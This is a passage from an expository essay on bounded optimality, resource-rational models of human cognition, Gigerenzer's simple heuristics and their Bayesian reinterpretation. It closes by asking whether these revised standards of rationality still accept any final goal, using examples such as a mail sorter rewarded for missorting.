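The designer also has to know how good each rule is. Russell and Subramanian showed that the designer can learn this from examples with limited loss. Suppose each learned rule is almost certainly within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is almost certainly within 0.01 of the truth. The program built from these rules is then very likely to score within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the optimum.

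### Programs that need only a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is demanding, because a program loses the title if another one is a millisecond faster. Computer scientists usually ignore such differences and ask how running time grows with the size of the problem. Russell and Subramanian defined asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

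V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀

Once problems are complex enough, l on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any program on the original machine. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because these programs control when they stop and the environment keeps changing while they run. For ordinary problems with one correct answer, where only the speed of finding it matters, the definition is equivalent to the usual notion of an optimal algorithm.

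The program needs only a somewhat better machine if k is 4, but the property is of little practical interest if k is a billion. Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous. The property would also be of little practical interest if n₀ were large, since every problem people actually have could be smaller than n₀.

They also described a universal program that is asymptotically optimal whatever the time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three rules above, it does nothing, runs the quick rule twice and then runs the slow rule. On a machine four times faster, it finishes the quick rule after half a second and the slow rule after 2.75 seconds. At every moment its answer is at least as good as that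 of the quick-then-medium program on the original machine.

With the deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, the universal program scores about 0.55 on the faster machine, where the best possible score is about 0.58. Not knowing the time pressure in advance therefore lowers the score only slightly. On the original machine, however, the universal program doesn't finish the slow rule by the last possible deadline and scores only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program.

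The factor of four comes from doubling the length of each run. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the interruption comes just before 15 seconds, the longest completed run took four seconds, slightly more than a quarter of the time used. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that no schedule of repeated runs can guarantee a ratio better than 4 if the interruption may come at any time.

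Predicting the interruption can help. If it is predicted for 15 seconds, the eight-second run will just have finished, and the ratio falls to about 2. But an interruption a moment earlier brings the ratio back to almost 4. Probabilistic predictions are less sensitive to such small errors. Given the probability of each interruption time, Angelopoulos and colleagues found schedules with an average ratio arbitrarily close to 2.77 or better, which still guarantee a ratio of 4 if the prediction is completely wrong.

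The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can run until the signal comes. If an answer instead loses value with each second of delay, no signal comes, and the designer has to supply a standard that depends on how much value is lost. The program then stops at the first answer that meets it. Russell and Subramanian call this standard an aspiration level, so Simon's rule is one part of an asymptotically optimal program. They objected that Simon's work allowed people to calculate the best aspiration level in some cases but did not allow for changes to the rest of the agent's design.

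### Relative to a machine and its problems

Bounded optimality is relative to a machine, so changing the machine can change which program is best. If a computer ran the three rules twice as fast, with the same deadlines, the slow rule would finish after 3.5 seconds and score 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while the medium rule would score 0.375. Russell and Subramanian speculated that asymptotically optimal designs would remain stable across a fairly wide range of speeds, provided the machine was neither tiny nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions.

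Bounded optimality also sets no minimum level of ability. A pocket calculator running the best chess program it can hold is bounded-optimal, even if it loses to beginners. The standard measures how well a program uses its machine, so one has to compare the values of V for two agents to tell which is more capable.

The best program depends on the problems the agent is expected to face as much as on the machine. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, called bounded optimality "the right goal" for designing agents but found no obvious way to decide which problems a designer should plan for. His example is an agent that must predict 100 yes-or-no outcomes and gets one point for each correct prediction. Several standard learning methods would suit this agent, but none is clearly best across different kinds of data, even if the designer specifies exactly how much computing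 the agent can do.

One way to avoid choosing the problems by hand is to include all of them. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains, an idealized agent called AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. An environment described by an ℓ-bit program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. But a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the designer still has to choose the computer. Simple environments can also take a lot of computation to predict.

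Das pointed out that an agent with many tasks may have to do each less well than it could. Suppose a machine with eight megabytes of memory has to play chess and sort mail, and the best chess program for it fills all eight. The best program for both tasks must use a smaller chess player. Someone who tested only its chess could wrongly conclude that its designer had made a mistake.

### How much the standard asks of the designer

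A machine can by definition run its bounded-optimal program, but the designer may be unable to find that program. Das observed that designing such an agent is usually intractable, and that bounded optimality has "shifted the burden of rationality to the designer". Russell and Subramanian report that John Binder proved a hardness result even for the simple lists of rules. For some deadline patterns, any method that can learn the pattern only by looking up one probability at a time may need exponentially many lookups to find the exact optimum.

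Shifting the burden from the program to its designer still helps, because the designer can spend a year on a program that makes a million decisions a day and might have only a second for each. But the designer can face the same regress of deliberation when deciding how long to keep looking for a better program. Das settled for the best known program, tested on realistic problems.

Another difficulty is that a designer would have to be logically omniscient to be sure of choosing the best program, even though the machine no longer has to be. Suppose, as in Savage's bet on a digit of π, that a machine's only task is to name one remote digit, and the digit is 7. The best program prints "7" immediately. The machine can run that program, so the program is bounded-optimal by the definition, but nobody could identify it without first working out the digit.

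A wider range of bets reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the best program would still store as many correct digits of π as fit in memory. A designer could instead treat all ten digits as equally likely, but would then need a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematical facts. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) aims to provide one for agents with limited computing power. It starts from the intuition that if such an agent cannot predict the digits of π better than chance, it is rational to bet accordingly.

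It is also unclear what bounded optimality implies about single actions. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) took the strong view that "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". He held that there is no answer to the question of what to do when one cannot calculate what to do, and that one can only ask how an agent should be configured to do best on average. This gives him a reply to Thorstad's objection that a sensible policy can excuse a silly answer. Russell can accept that someone who says the ball costs 10 cents may be running an excellent program without calling the answer rational.

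But people also evaluate single actions, with good reason. When the best chess program for a machine loses its queen for nothing, the move is a blunder, and the designer will try to prevent more of them. The designer can still use U to compare the move with the alternatives in that position. Bounded optimality therefore keeps the classical ranking of outcomes and changes only the designer's responsibility, which is to have the best available program, even though it may sometimes blunder.

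Russell and Subramanian proved optimality only for very simple agents that did not learn while running, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs. A small program that learns may have no stable best form, because it has to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances change. They claimed that AI could usefully be defined as the study of bounded optimality, but added that this "may, or may not, stand the test of time". In 2017 Russell still defended starting with very restricted machines and environments and finding the best program for each. He named bounded optimality as one of the two contributions from that period that made him most proud.

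### Later work on limited programs

*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) uses bounded optimality to examine existing programs that choose a learning method for a given set of data. Such a program has to decide which methods to try and when to stop, because each trial uses some of its limited time. Several tools do this sensibly, for example by starting with methods that worked on earlier data, but the researchers had the impression that none did so in a provably optimal way.

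Other work measures how much an agent loses because its environment keeps changing while it computes. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) compares a learning agent with an ideal one and divides the shortfall into three parts. One part comes from having to learn. According to *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another comes from acting too rarely, and the third from acting on outdated observations. A network with N layers can act up to N times as often if its layers work in parallel on successive observations, but each action still reflects an old observation, so the loss from delay remains.

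Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that more computing time can allow arbitrarily large improvements in a policy's performance. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state of the environment. They considered policies that fit within a fixed program length and must decide within a set number of steps, which depends on the length n of the state's description. For any chosen margin, there is a task on which the best policy allowed about n³ steps outperforms every policy allowed only about n² steps by at least that margin.

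Ghugare and colleagues also proved that on some tasks, the best policy with little computing time matches the optimal policy on every training problem but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer problems. A designer who assumed the training problems were representative would see no reason to prefer the slower program. In their experiments on 31 tasks, networks generally did better when they repeated part of their computation more times. On longer problems, these networks also outperformed conventional networks with up to five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

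For a known deadline or a fixed time cost, the best program in Russell and Subramanian's model runs a single rule, which takes the same time on every input. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) showed how wasteful this can be when some inputs are harder than others. In the paper's constructed tasks, where hard states are rare, a policy that always takes the same time has to allow enough for the hardest state, so it needs more than n² steps on every input. A policy that stops early on easy states makes equally good decisions in an average number of steps at most proportional to n. Its advantage grows without limit as n increases.

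Rusch and colleagues then trained a network that repeats its computation until the action it would choose hardly changes from one repetition to the next. In a puzzle about pushing boxes around a small maze, it succeeded about twice as often as a standard network with 16 times as many parameters. When it solved a puzzle, it used more repetitions in positions further from the solution. The stopping rule is still simple, and it could end the computation just before another repetition would have changed the action. The experiments compare the network with a few other designs, so they show that it uses its parameters well but not that it is the best program its machine could run.

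## Computational rationality, and the case for simple rules

Russell and Subramanian's approach starts with a known machine and looks for its best program. Psychologists can observe what people do but not the mental machinery behind it, so the research programme called computational rationality starts from behaviour. It assumes that people run something close to the best program for their minds, and uses this assumption to work out what their minds can and cannot do. Lewis, Howes and Singh set out the method formally in *Computational Rationality* (2014). Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum used the same name in 2015 for a common approach to brains, minds and machines. Lieder and Griffiths called their version resource rationality in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020).

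*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes an odd contrast that the programme could explain. Psychologists often see people as error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people solve efficiently. Limited computing power could account for both views, because it forces people to take shortcuts that sometimes fail and has also made them good at using the little computing power they have.

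### Working back from behaviour

Lieder and Griffiths divide the method into five steps:

1. Describe the task and what would count as solving it.
2. Assume a mental machine, meaning a set of basic operations and what each one costs.
3. Derive the program that makes the best use of that machine.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the task or the machine and repeat, or stop once the assumptions are realistic enough.

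Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from 1999. People heard a tone and saw a pattern, and had to respond aloud to the tone before pressing a button in response to the pattern. They earned points for speed but lost points for responding in the wrong order. Response times vary from trial to trial, so anyone who aims for a very short gap between the responses will sometimes reverse them. The best gap for each person therefore depends on how much their response times vary.

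The researchers compared a machine that could select only one response at a time with one that could select both at once. For each machine, they found the program that earned the most points, without using the data they wanted to explain. The predictions accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in the timing of the second response, depending on the experiment, and those of the one-at-a-time machine were significantly closer to the human times.

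The best program for either machine responds more slowly to the second of two signals when it follows closely on the first. Even a machine that could select both responses at once would delay one if the penalty for reversing their order were large enough. Many psychologists had taken the same delay in people as evidence that the mind selects responses one at a time, and the analysis undermined that argument.

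A further study tested whether people adapt to what they are paid for. Participants looked at six strings of four letters and decided whether all six were words. Three payment schemes put different weights on speed and accuracy. Although payment depended only on the final button press, the best program looks at each string for less time when speed earns more, and participants did the same. The researchers then removed realistic delays from the assumed machine, such as the time a signal takes to travel from eye to brain. The predictions got worse, even when the researchers fitted the machine's noise level to the data.

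The theorist, not the person being modelled, calculates the best program. Lewis and colleagues leave open whether evolution, culture or individual learning found the program that people run. People therefore do not face a regress of deliberating about how to deliberate, but the theory depends on some process that finds good programs. Lieder (2020) reports evidence for one such process, in which people in a new environment gradually learn to make better use of their time and mental resources.

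For single decisions, Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic h* as the one that maximizes the value of its result minus its cost:

h* = argmax { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] }, over all heuristics h that the brain can execute

They derive this from a formula that covers a whole life and, like Russell and Subramanian's, has no separate penalty for thinking. The formula for h* includes one only because it covers a single decision at a time, and the time and attention spent on that decision are not available for later ones. If a shopper's next-best use of a minute is worth 50 cents to him, spending three minutes comparing two jams costs him €1.50.

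### The price of departing from a habit

To apply that formula, a theorist needs a list of mental operations and their costs. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a version that does without one. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an agent starts from a default policy p₀, which gives the probability that it would take each action without further thought. It then chooses new probabilities p to maximize

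Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

U(a) is the utility of action a, so the first sum is expected utility. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the default, and is zero if they have not moved. The number β sets what *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* calls the exchange rate between information and utility: each unit of divergence costs 1/β units of utility. The best probabilities are

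p(a) = p₀(a) × e^(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a commuter takes the main road nine mornings in ten and a side road otherwise. Today there are roadworks, so the main road is worth 1 and the side road is worth 2.

| β | Probability of taking the side road |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.96% |

At β = 0 she follows her habit whatever the roads are worth. As β grows without limit, she becomes what *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) calls a perfectly rational agent. At β = 2 her expected utility is 1.45, and a deduction of 0.20 for information leaves 1.25. If she took the side road for certain, she would get 2, but the deduction would be 1.15, leaving 0.85. Following her habit would give 1.1 with no deduction. She never takes a road that has zero probability under her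 default, however large β is.

She can produce these probabilities without calculating any divergence. With β = 2, she imagines a road at random according to her habits. If it is the side road, she takes it. If it is the main road, she takes it with probability e^(−2), about 14%, and otherwise imagines again. She ends up on the side road 45% of the time, after imagining 4.5 roads on average. With β = 5 she would imagine about 9.4. According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), an agent whose planning is interrupted looks to an observer as if it were optimizing the formula. Unlike in Russell's metareasoning, the agent does not reason about the resources its planning uses, so this approach avoids the regress.

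But distance from a default is a poor measure of some kinds of effort. Suppose someone must name a remote digit of π and starts with all ten digits equally likely. Moving to the right answer takes log 10 units of information. Choosing the one marked door among ten takes the same amount, although anyone can do that at a glance. Ortega and Braun left the question of how their measure relates to ordinary resources, such as time and memory, to future work.

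### How much people think before they choose

In the experiments that Simon reported, people predicting a random sequence named each symbol about as often as it appeared, so they were right 58% of the time instead of 70%. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) offered an explanation of such behaviour in *One and Done?*. People often seem to decide from one or a few samples of their beliefs, as if they recalled a single past case and went by that. The researchers asked how many samples an agent should take to earn the most over a long series of decisions, given that sampling takes time, and found that the best number was very small.

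An example with invented times shows why. Suppose each prediction takes ten seconds, plus one second for every case the subject recalls. If he recalls one case, he is right 58% of the time and makes about 190 correct predictions an hour. If he recalls three cases and goes with the majority, he is right 61% of the time but makes only about 170 correct predictions an hour. Tossing a coin, without recalling any cases, would give 180. If the base time were 50 seconds instead of ten, an extra second would matter less, and recalling three cases would be slightly better than recalling one.

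The explanation assumes that the subject can consult his beliefs only by sampling from them. A subject who has noticed which symbol is more common could name it every time without recalling anything, and would make 252 correct predictions an hour. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people moved towards this better strategy as the money at stake increased. The sampling account predicts this shift, since higher stakes justify more samples. But greater attention could also explain it, so the shift does not show how many samples people take.

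Planning experiments record thinking more directly. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues had people plan routes on a screen that hid the reward at each location until they clicked on it. Each click had a cost, and the order of clicks showed what the person had considered and when. The researchers derived the best planning strategy for several kinds of environment. Familiar heuristics, such as always exploring the most promising route first, came close to the best strategy in some environments but not in others. People changed how they planned to suit the environment, and no single heuristic described them as well as the optimal model did. But they departed from that model in systematic ways, which the researchers thought might reflect further limits they had not identified.

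In an earlier study from the same line of work, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, but their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Evidently, quite different strategies can do almost equally well. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that in such cases little pushes evolution or learning toward the best one. Near-optimal performance is therefore weak evidence that someone is using the optimal strategy.

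Some results count more clearly against the programme. In one common task, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. In a standard model of this task, people add up the evidence for each answer and respond once the difference reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes answers more accurate but slower, and Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated the threshold that earns the most reward per second. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen reported in 2014 that people gather more evidence than this before they answer, whereas the usual criticism of human judgement is that people think too little.

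The method has also uncovered a simple rule that nobody had described before. In a gambling task, the payoff of each bet depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People knew the probability of each colour but had to click to see what each bet would pay. A computer searched for the best strategy for cases where the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the rest. The strategy it found was to look only at the payoffs for that colour and take the first bet whose payoff was high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule on the kind of problem for which it is best. The rule combines Simon's satisficing with another rule, called take-the-best, whose inventors had a very different explanation of why simple rules work.

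### Rules that predict better by ignoring information

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer agrees with Simon that people use heuristics, but denies that these are solutions to a constrained optimization problem. He considers a heuristic good when it suits the environment where a person uses it, and calls this fit ecological rationality. Adding the time and effort of thinking to a maximization problem makes the problem harder, and the person seldom has the probabilities it requires. Gigerenzer also rejects the assumption that ignoring information makes people less accurate.

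Take-the-best is his main example. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and knows a few facts about each. She looks first at the fact that has been the most reliable guide, such as whether the city is a national capital. If one city is a capital and the other is not, she chooses the capital and stops. Otherwise, she goes on to the next most reliable fact. She never adds up evidence, so one reliable fact outweighs any number of less reliable ones.

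In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several clues, on 20 sets of real data. They also tested tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. The questions included which of two schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses had sold for more. Each method learned from half of the cases and then predicted the other half.

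| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the cases used to fit it and worst on new ones. The differences are small, but one would not expect a rule that uses a third of the information to win at all.

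Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts: the square of its bias, its variance, and noise that no method can remove. Bias is how far the method's average answer, taken over many different samples, is from the truth. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Flexible methods such as regression usually have little bias, but with few data they fit accidents of the sample and so have high variance.

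Suppose a bus is 10 minutes late on average, and its daily delay has a variance of 16. One commuter estimates the average from the days she has observed. Another assumes 8 minutes, whatever he observes. A third takes the midpoint of their estimates. The table gives each commuter's average squared error.

| Estimate of the average delay | After 2 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the observed days | 8 | 1.6 |
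| Always 8 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Midpoint of the two | 3 | 1.4 |

After two days, the commuter who ignores all the evidence does better than the one who relies on it. His estimate is always off by 2 minutes, a squared error of 4, while her average still varies a great deal. After ten days she does better. His advantage also depends on his assumption being close to the truth. If he had assumed that the bus was always on time, his squared error would be 100.

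Take-the-best also does well in environments that suit it. If the correct weights of three clues are 4, 2 and 1, the first clue outweighs the other two together, so take-the-best gives the same answers as a calculation with the correct weights, without having to estimate them. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the second and third clues together can outweigh the first, and the rule will sometimes be wrong. Simple rules also need few examples. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied three families of them, including rules like take-the-best, on 63 natural data sets and found that a few examples were enough for substantial progress.

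These results are evidence against the view that people use heuristics only because better methods take too much effort. Regression did worse on new cases even though a computer did all the calculations. Even a person with unlimited computing power would have had reason not to use regression if they had only the same few examples.

### Extreme priors and limited knowledge

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that the less-is-more results do not show that ignoring information is best. In Bayesian inference, a person starts with a prior, the probabilities they give each hypothesis before seeing the data, and revises those probabilities in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. The commuter who always assumes 8 minutes behaves as if their prior were too strong for any evidence to change, while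 the commuter who relies only on the observed days behaves as if they had almost no prior.

Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are both limits of Bayesian models. The prior favours equal weights for all the clues in the model for tallying, and treating the clues as unrelated in the model for take-the-best. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, each model makes the same choices as its heuristic, and as the prior weakens, the model turns into ordinary regression. In their simulations, which reused the data sets of the earlier contest, some model between the two extremes always did best, as the midpoint does in the bus example. They concluded that heuristics do well because they build in roughly correct assumptions about the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

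This counters the claim that discarding information can be optimal in itself, but it leaves out the effort of computing. Using an intermediate model means choosing how strong the prior should be and then calculating with it. If that gains one or two percentage points over take-the-best, a person who has to choose in a few seconds may still do better with the heuristic. The case for the heuristic then rests on both its fit with the environment and the effort it saves.

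Lieder and Griffiths can accommodate much of what Gigerenzer says. They agree that a clever simple rule can beat a complex one that uses more data, and they describe resource rationality as a non-standard version of ecological rationality. They also give a second definition of the best heuristic, for people who do not know their environment exactly. It averages a heuristic's performance over all the environments consistent with what the person, or their ancestors, have learned. By this definition, a rule that predicts well from few examples can be best even if thinking took no time or effort. The person's limited knowledge then explains why the rule succeeds, and limited computing power may explain little of it.

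Gigerenzer's objection that nobody could solve the optimization problem has less force against this programme than against an economist who expects shoppers to solve it in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths say that people almost never have to, because evolution and learning have usually already produced a suitable heuristic. But a theorist still has to specify the problem. In a commentary on their article, Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues pointed out that people deciding whom to marry or which house to buy cannot specify probabilities they would trust. Someone may have no idea how to value a difference of $800 between two houses that cost about $250,000, yet be sure that $900,000 is too much. Lieder and Griffiths concede that researchers have so far applied their method only to laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure.

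### Whether the method can fit anything

A researcher who assumes that people are optimal can explain an apparent mistake by changing assumptions about the task, the goal, the environment or the machine. A well-known reasoning problem shows how much freedom this gives the researcher. Four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they would turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with a number other than 7 would break the rule. In one set of results, 4% of people chose these cards, while 46% chose A and 7.

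Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested in 1994 that people treat the problem as learning whether a rule holds in the world at large, where the properties that rules mention are usually rare. If few cards have an A, finding one behind the 7 would be unlikely unless the rule were true, so the 7 is worth turning over. Lewis and colleagues calculated the value of both choices for two goals and two environments. In the environment with rare properties, 10% of cards have an A and 10% have a 7. In the other, both figures are 60%.

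| Goal | Properties | Value of choosing A and 7 | Value of choosing A and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain information | Rare | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| Gain information | Common | 46.3 | 86.3 |
| Check these four cards | Rare | 99 | 100 |
| Check these four cards | Common | 76 | 100 |

The most popular answer is best only with the first combination. This explains the answer if people have that goal and learned to reason in such an environment. But a third of the participants turned over only the A. Lewis and colleagues suggest that some of these people were more sensitive to the time thinking takes, and that the 4% who answered correctly may have had the goal of checking the cards. If researchers can attribute a different goal to each group after seeing its answers, they can make almost any answer optimal.

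Researchers have similar freedom in choosing which limits to assume. Christopher Bates and colleagues complained that resource-rational analysis "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Researchers assume limited time when they study decisions, limited storage when they study memory, and a limited number of variables when they study reasoning. Adam Sanborn and colleagues gave the example of the systematic errors people make when they judge the probability of combined events, such as two things both happening. In one theory, people average the separate probabilities, which is robust to noise. In another, they use the mathematics of quantum theory, which saves storage. In a third, they draw a few samples, which saves time. Each theory has its own resource-rational justification, and the assumed limits are probably incompatible, so the principle that people use their resources well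 is not enough to determine which theory is right.

When no plausible cognitive limit explains a failure, a researcher can look to the environment for an explanation. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that the brain's capacity alone does not explain many everyday memory failures. Lieder and Griffiths agreed, but suggested that human memory may be close to optimal for problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way and dealing with one another, rather than for memorizing ten-digit numbers. This may be true, but the demands of ancestral environments are much harder to measure than response times in a laboratory.

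The programme's leading figures assume that people are optimal and do not claim to test it. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) wrote that the assumption is "maintained (but not tested)", and that a failed prediction is an opportunity to revise the theory of the bounds. On this approach, the finding that people watch the moving dots for too long is a reason to look for a limit or goal that the model left out. Rahnev's *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans* separated the method from the claim that people use their resources well. Lieder and Griffiths report him as arguing that even a long run of successful models would show only that the assumption is useful. They accept this, and compare the assumption to a device for searching the endless number of mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour.

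The defence justifies the method, but it limits what the method can show about human rationality. Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that psychologists should redefine a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality, and that people may turn out to be much more rational than we thought. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to show that heuristics are optimal given the limits people actually have, rather than limits chosen to make the heuristics optimal.

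Bates and colleagues would reduce this freedom by allowing only limits on how much information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits concern how much computation a person can do with information already available, and that a shortage of time differs from a small memory. They recommend measuring limits independently and testing a model on behaviour it was not designed to explain. They admit that in practice researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behaviour they are trying to explain, which makes the models hard to refute.

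The experiment with the tone and the pattern shows that researchers can sometimes do better. In the one version where participants differed enough from one another, the researchers estimated the duration of each person's mental operations from data other than the responses they wanted to explain. They then derived the best program for each person, and these programs predicted a significant part of the differences between participants. If the predictions had failed, the researchers could still have revised the assumed machine, but not by choosing whichever durations best fitted those responses.

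## Whether the revised standards still accept any goal

In the experiment with the tone and the pattern, Lewis and colleagues worked out the best program for people who were paid to respond quickly and in the right order. If the experimenters had paid for slow, reversed responses, they could have used the same method to find the best program for that. This suggests a way to test neutral assessment, the claim that the standard of rationality rules out no final goal as such. We can put a different utility function into each revised standard and see whether the standard still works. The most severe version reverses the function, so that the agent most wants what it used to want least.

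Bounded optimality, which picks out the best program for a given machine, passes easily. Because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, one of them has the highest value V whatever the utility function is. One also has the lowest, and that program is the best one for the reversed function:

argmax −V(l, M, E) = argmin V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Russell and Subramanian put no restriction on what the utility function rewards. They wrote that it should be seen as "external to the agent and its environment", and that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. The program doesn't need to represent the utility function.

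Good's type II rationality also accepts any goal. In the earlier example, where action A is worth 10 and action B turns out to be worth either 4 or 12, computing raises the expected result by 1. For an agent with the opposite preferences, A is worth −10 and B is worth −4 or −12. Without computing, this agent takes B and gets −8 on average. If it computes, it takes B when B is worth −4 and A otherwise, which gives −7 on average. Leaving aside the resources it uses, the computation is worth 1 unit to both agents, and its value is always the same for both when there are only two options.

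A satisficer can set a minimum acceptable result for any goal, and a simple rule can serve any purpose that depends on the answers it gives. A burglar could use take-the-best to guess which of two houses holds more cash, and how often he is right would depend on his clues, whatever he plans to do with the cash.

### Simon's hired gun

Simon drew the same conclusion about reason in general. In his Stanford lectures, *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental. It cannot tell us where to go". He compared it to a hired gun that will work for good or bad goals. He argued that there are no conclusions without premises. Someone reasoning about what to do needs premises about what is worth achieving as well as about the facts, and anyone who tries to justify the value premises by logic needs further value premises.

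Simon illustrated this with Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, in a passage reprinted in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One’s Thinking* (2022). If one accepted Hitler's false claims about who had caused Europe's economic troubles, Simon wrote, much of the Nazi programme would be consistent with concern for the welfare of Germans, which nobody would call an evil goal. But Hitler also drew a sharp line between "we" and "they", and held that any violence against "they" was justified if it helped "we". Simon thought the book's faults lay in its alleged facts and its values, and that its reasoning was no worse than that of most persuasive writing. He concluded that reason could not have been the main defence against Nazism: "Our principal shield was contrary factual beliefs and values." Readers can use reason to see that the programme conflicts with their wish not to harm others, but only if they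 already have that wish.

An agent with unlimited computing power would need value premises just as much as a person does, so this argument does not depend on the limits on human thinking that Simon had studied for decades.

Simon did reject the classical assumption that economic man has "a well-organized and stable system of preferences" (quoted in Daston 2015, *Simon and the Sirens*). The job seeker in Simon's 1955 model has only a separate minimum for each goal, and may be unable to rank two acceptable jobs. In 1983 Simon added that different choices bring different values to mind. Someone buying a car, for example, thinks about trips and forgets the pleasure of giving dinner parties. Dieters benefit from keeping tempting food out of sight, which would be pointless if a single consistent utility function governed all their choices.

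Simon's rule replaces the complete ranking with minimum requirements, but those requirements can still serve any goal. A blackmailer may insist on at least €10,000 and at least one public apology, and the rule works for him as well as for the job seeker. The revised standard is more permissive than the classical one because classical theory could criticise preferences only for breaking its axioms, and Simon gave up one of them, completeness.

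### Goals that are easy or hard to serve

Limits do affect how well an agent can serve a particular goal. A machine rewarded for losing at chess needs no knowledge of the game, because it can lose every game on time by never moving. Losing is this easy because the opponent is trying to win. A comment on the online post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* mentions Stuart Russell's example of suicide chess, which has nearly the same rules as chess, but both players try to lose their pieces, so losing them takes skill.

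The simulated mail sorter can be used to measure the difference. Suppose there are ten bins, each equally likely to be the right one for the next letter. The machine reads zip codes as accurately as before, and a misread code is equally likely to point to any of the nine wrong bins. The table compares three goals that a designer might reward.

| Goal | Success without reading | After one second | After five seconds |
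|---|---|---|---|
| The right bin | 10% | 59% | 99% |
| Any wrong bin | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |
| The bin just after the right one | 10% | 59% | 99% |

A machine rewarded for putting letters in the wrong bins succeeds 90% of the time by choosing at random. It does slightly better if it reads each letter and avoids the bin indicated, but the gain may not be worth the time. Suppose the machine reads for a whole number of seconds, and each second reduces the value of the result by as much as a drop of ten percentage points in success. The best program for correct sorting then reads for two seconds, while the best program for missorting doesn't read at all.

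A destructive goal can be as hard to achieve as a constructive one. A saboteur who wants every letter to go one bin too far has to read the codes as accurately as an honest sorter does. Missorting is easy when the saboteur will accept any wrong bin, because nine out of ten bins are wrong.

An agent's habits can also favour one goal over another. In Ortega and Braun's model, a commuter who habitually takes the main road chooses the side road she prefers on only 45% of mornings when β = 2. If her preference were reversed, she would take the main road on more than 98% of mornings, because her habit would match her goal.

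Free combination is the claim that any final goal can go with any level of competence. Assessing it requires a measure of competence that applies to agents with different goals, such as how well they predict and plan. Success at the agent's own goal is a poor measure, because a 90% success rate takes great skill for some goals and none for others.

### Goals too large to store

Memory limits how complex a goal an agent can hold. Suppose outcomes differ in n yes-or-no features, giving 2^n possible outcomes, and a goal marks each outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Listing such a goal takes one bit per outcome. A computer with eight megabytes of memory holds 2^26 bits, so a list for 26 features would fill it and leave no room for a program to use the list. With 27 features, there are far more possible goals than programs the machine can hold, so no compression method could make every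 goal fit.

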